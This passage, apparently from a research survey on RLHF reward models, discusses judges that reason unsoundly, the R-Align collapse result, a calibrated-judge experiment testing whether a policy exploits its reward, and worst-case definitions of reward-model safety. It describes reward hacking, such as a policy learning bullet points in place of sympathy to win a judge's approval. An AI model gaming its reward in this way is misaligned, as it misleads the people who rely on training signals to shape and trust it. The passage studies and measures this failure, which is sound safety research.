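The clearest single case is in *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compared two judges, language models that write out reasons before choosing the better of two responses. The judges scored within 0.6 percentage points of each other on three benchmarks. *R-Align* then used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the other collapsed.

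On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, the judge that led to collapse gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, against 40% for the other judge. In one illustration, a judge correctly picks the sympathetic reply to an upset user, but does so because the reply has bullet points. A policy trained on such a judge can learn to produce bullet points instead of sympathy. This is causal confusion again, but here it shows in the judge's written reasons before any policy is trained.

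Comparing two judges cannot establish the cause, so Lai and colleagues also trained judges to give sound reasons as well as correct choices. For their 14-billion-parameter judge, this gave only slightly higher accuracy on HelpSteer3 than ordinary training (76.3% against 75.5%), but the share of unsound reasons was 29% instead of 47%. Policies trained with such judges improved consistently. The measure of soundness depends on the judgment of another model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and marked the judges' answers against them. Still, the result suggests that held-out comparisons can be more informative when they are used to check a judge's reasons as well as its choices.

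### A judge that stayed accurate during training

Most of these studies test the reward model before training and the policy afterwards. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) checked the reward on every response the policy produced during training. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, trained on mathematics problems with known answers. The reward was a 26-billion-parameter judge's probability that the final answer was correct. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models and then froze it.

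Training took 100 steps of 256 responses each, or 25,600 responses in total. A program compared every response with the answer key, which neither the policy nor the judge saw. For comparison, the researchers trained other policies on random rewards, on the answer key, and on an ordinary judge with the same underlying model and calibration procedure.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 | Calibration error on the policy's responses |
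|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | |
| Random | 72.8% | |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | 0.141 |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | 0.074 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | |

The calibrated judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout. If the policy had learned to fool the judge, the reward would have risen above the accuracy. Responses became longer, but they lengthened by the same amount when the answer key supplied the reward, so the added length was not a way of exploiting the judge.

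This is a counterexample to the idea that optimisation always ruins a learned reward. The judge was calibrated on other models' answers, and its calibration held up as the policy changed. The evidence is unusually direct because the answers were checkable, so the researchers knew the true reward of all 25,600 responses and did not have to rely on another reward model.

The same features limit what the result shows. To earn a high reward, a wrong answer must look right to a judge about 15 times the policy's size, and a small model may be unable to write such answers. A stronger policy, or a task such as giving advice, would allow many more bad answers that look good. The experiment also used one random seed and ran for only 100 steps, which may be too few for a rare exploit to spread. An exploit that appeared twice in 25,600 responses would not have noticeably changed the average.

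The experiment also doesn't show that calibration prevented exploitation. The ordinary judge had nearly twice the calibration error, and its rewards also stayed below the true values. The two resulting policies differed by 1.3 points, which was within the noise.

In a second run, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy only on 1,758 problems that it usually got wrong. The judge's average probability was now 0.28, while the true accuracy was 0.17. This gap is mostly due to prompt shift, since the calibration data mixed easy and hard problems. The policy still improved to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when trained with the answer key, but the difference is too small to be conclusive. The judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers stayed at 9–10%, so again there was no sign that the policy was learning to exploit it.

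### The worst case and the typical case

The worst-case definition of an unsafe distribution counts models that training may never produce. The faulty model in the three-response example makes a single isolated mistake, which a real network may rarely make because it scores responses by features they share. Almost every realistic dataset is also unsafe under this definition, so it is not much help in choosing between datasets.

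One could define safety by what training usually produces instead. For a failure probability $\delta$, the requirement would be

$$\Pr\big[\text{error}_D(\hat r) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ \text{regret}(\pi_{\hat r}) > L\big] \le \delta,$$

where the probability is over the comparisons that happen to be in the dataset and the network's random starting point. The smooth curves of Gao and Aouad and their colleagues give this approach some support. Networks trained in the same way failed at predictable points, which would be surprising if their errors were arbitrary.

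The worst-case definition can be defended on the grounds that an optimiser searches for errors instead of sampling them at random. Suppose a network overrates each of 1,000 bad responses with a probability of 1%, independently. Checking one of these responses at random will reveal an overrated one 1% of the time, but an optimiser that can reach all of them will find at least one overrated response with a probability of 99.996%. So a network can cause a bad policy without being the worst in its class, as long as it overrates something the optimiser can reach.

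The robot experiments show that ordinary training produces such networks. For the feeding robot, the signed difference is a simple function that fits the data but is wrong elsewhere, so a preference for simple functions does not prevent the failure. In the two-room task, the same procedure produced both good and bad networks, which would be a high failure rate under the typical-case definition.

On balance, the worst-case definition describes these robots well, because they could go anywhere and did. It looks too strict for a language model that stays close to its starting point, especially under best-of-N with a small N. Most RLHF falls between these two cases. Lai and colleagues saw a collapse with a judge that did as well as the other judge on every benchmark, which suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning can move a language model far enough from its starting point to fail.

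One experiment could separate the two positions more cleanly:

1. Choose a gold reward model, a starting policy and an optimiser, and build several datasets that cover the possible responses to different degrees.
2. On each dataset, train 100 reward networks from different random starts until they all have about the same held-out error.
3. For each dataset, also build a reward network with that same held-out error whose training deliberately raises the regret of the resulting policy.
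4. Optimise a policy against every network at several strengths, from best-of-4 to long reinforcement learning without a penalty, and measure the regret.

If the 100 ordinary networks keep regret low at every strength while the deliberately bad one does not, the worst-case definition includes failures that training avoids. If more of the ordinary networks fail as optimisation gets stronger, the definition describes strong optimisation fairly. Differences between the datasets would show how much coverage matters when held-out error is equal. Even 100 runs without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 3%, which may be too high for some uses.

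Parts of this experiment have been done. Gao and colleagues compared proxies with equal held-out loss, and McKinney and colleagues varied coverage, but neither team did both or built a deliberately bad network for comparison. Aouad and colleagues' test set has 8,192 responses with gold scores for each of 128 prompts, so a first version of the experiment could use best-of-N on those responses without training any policies.
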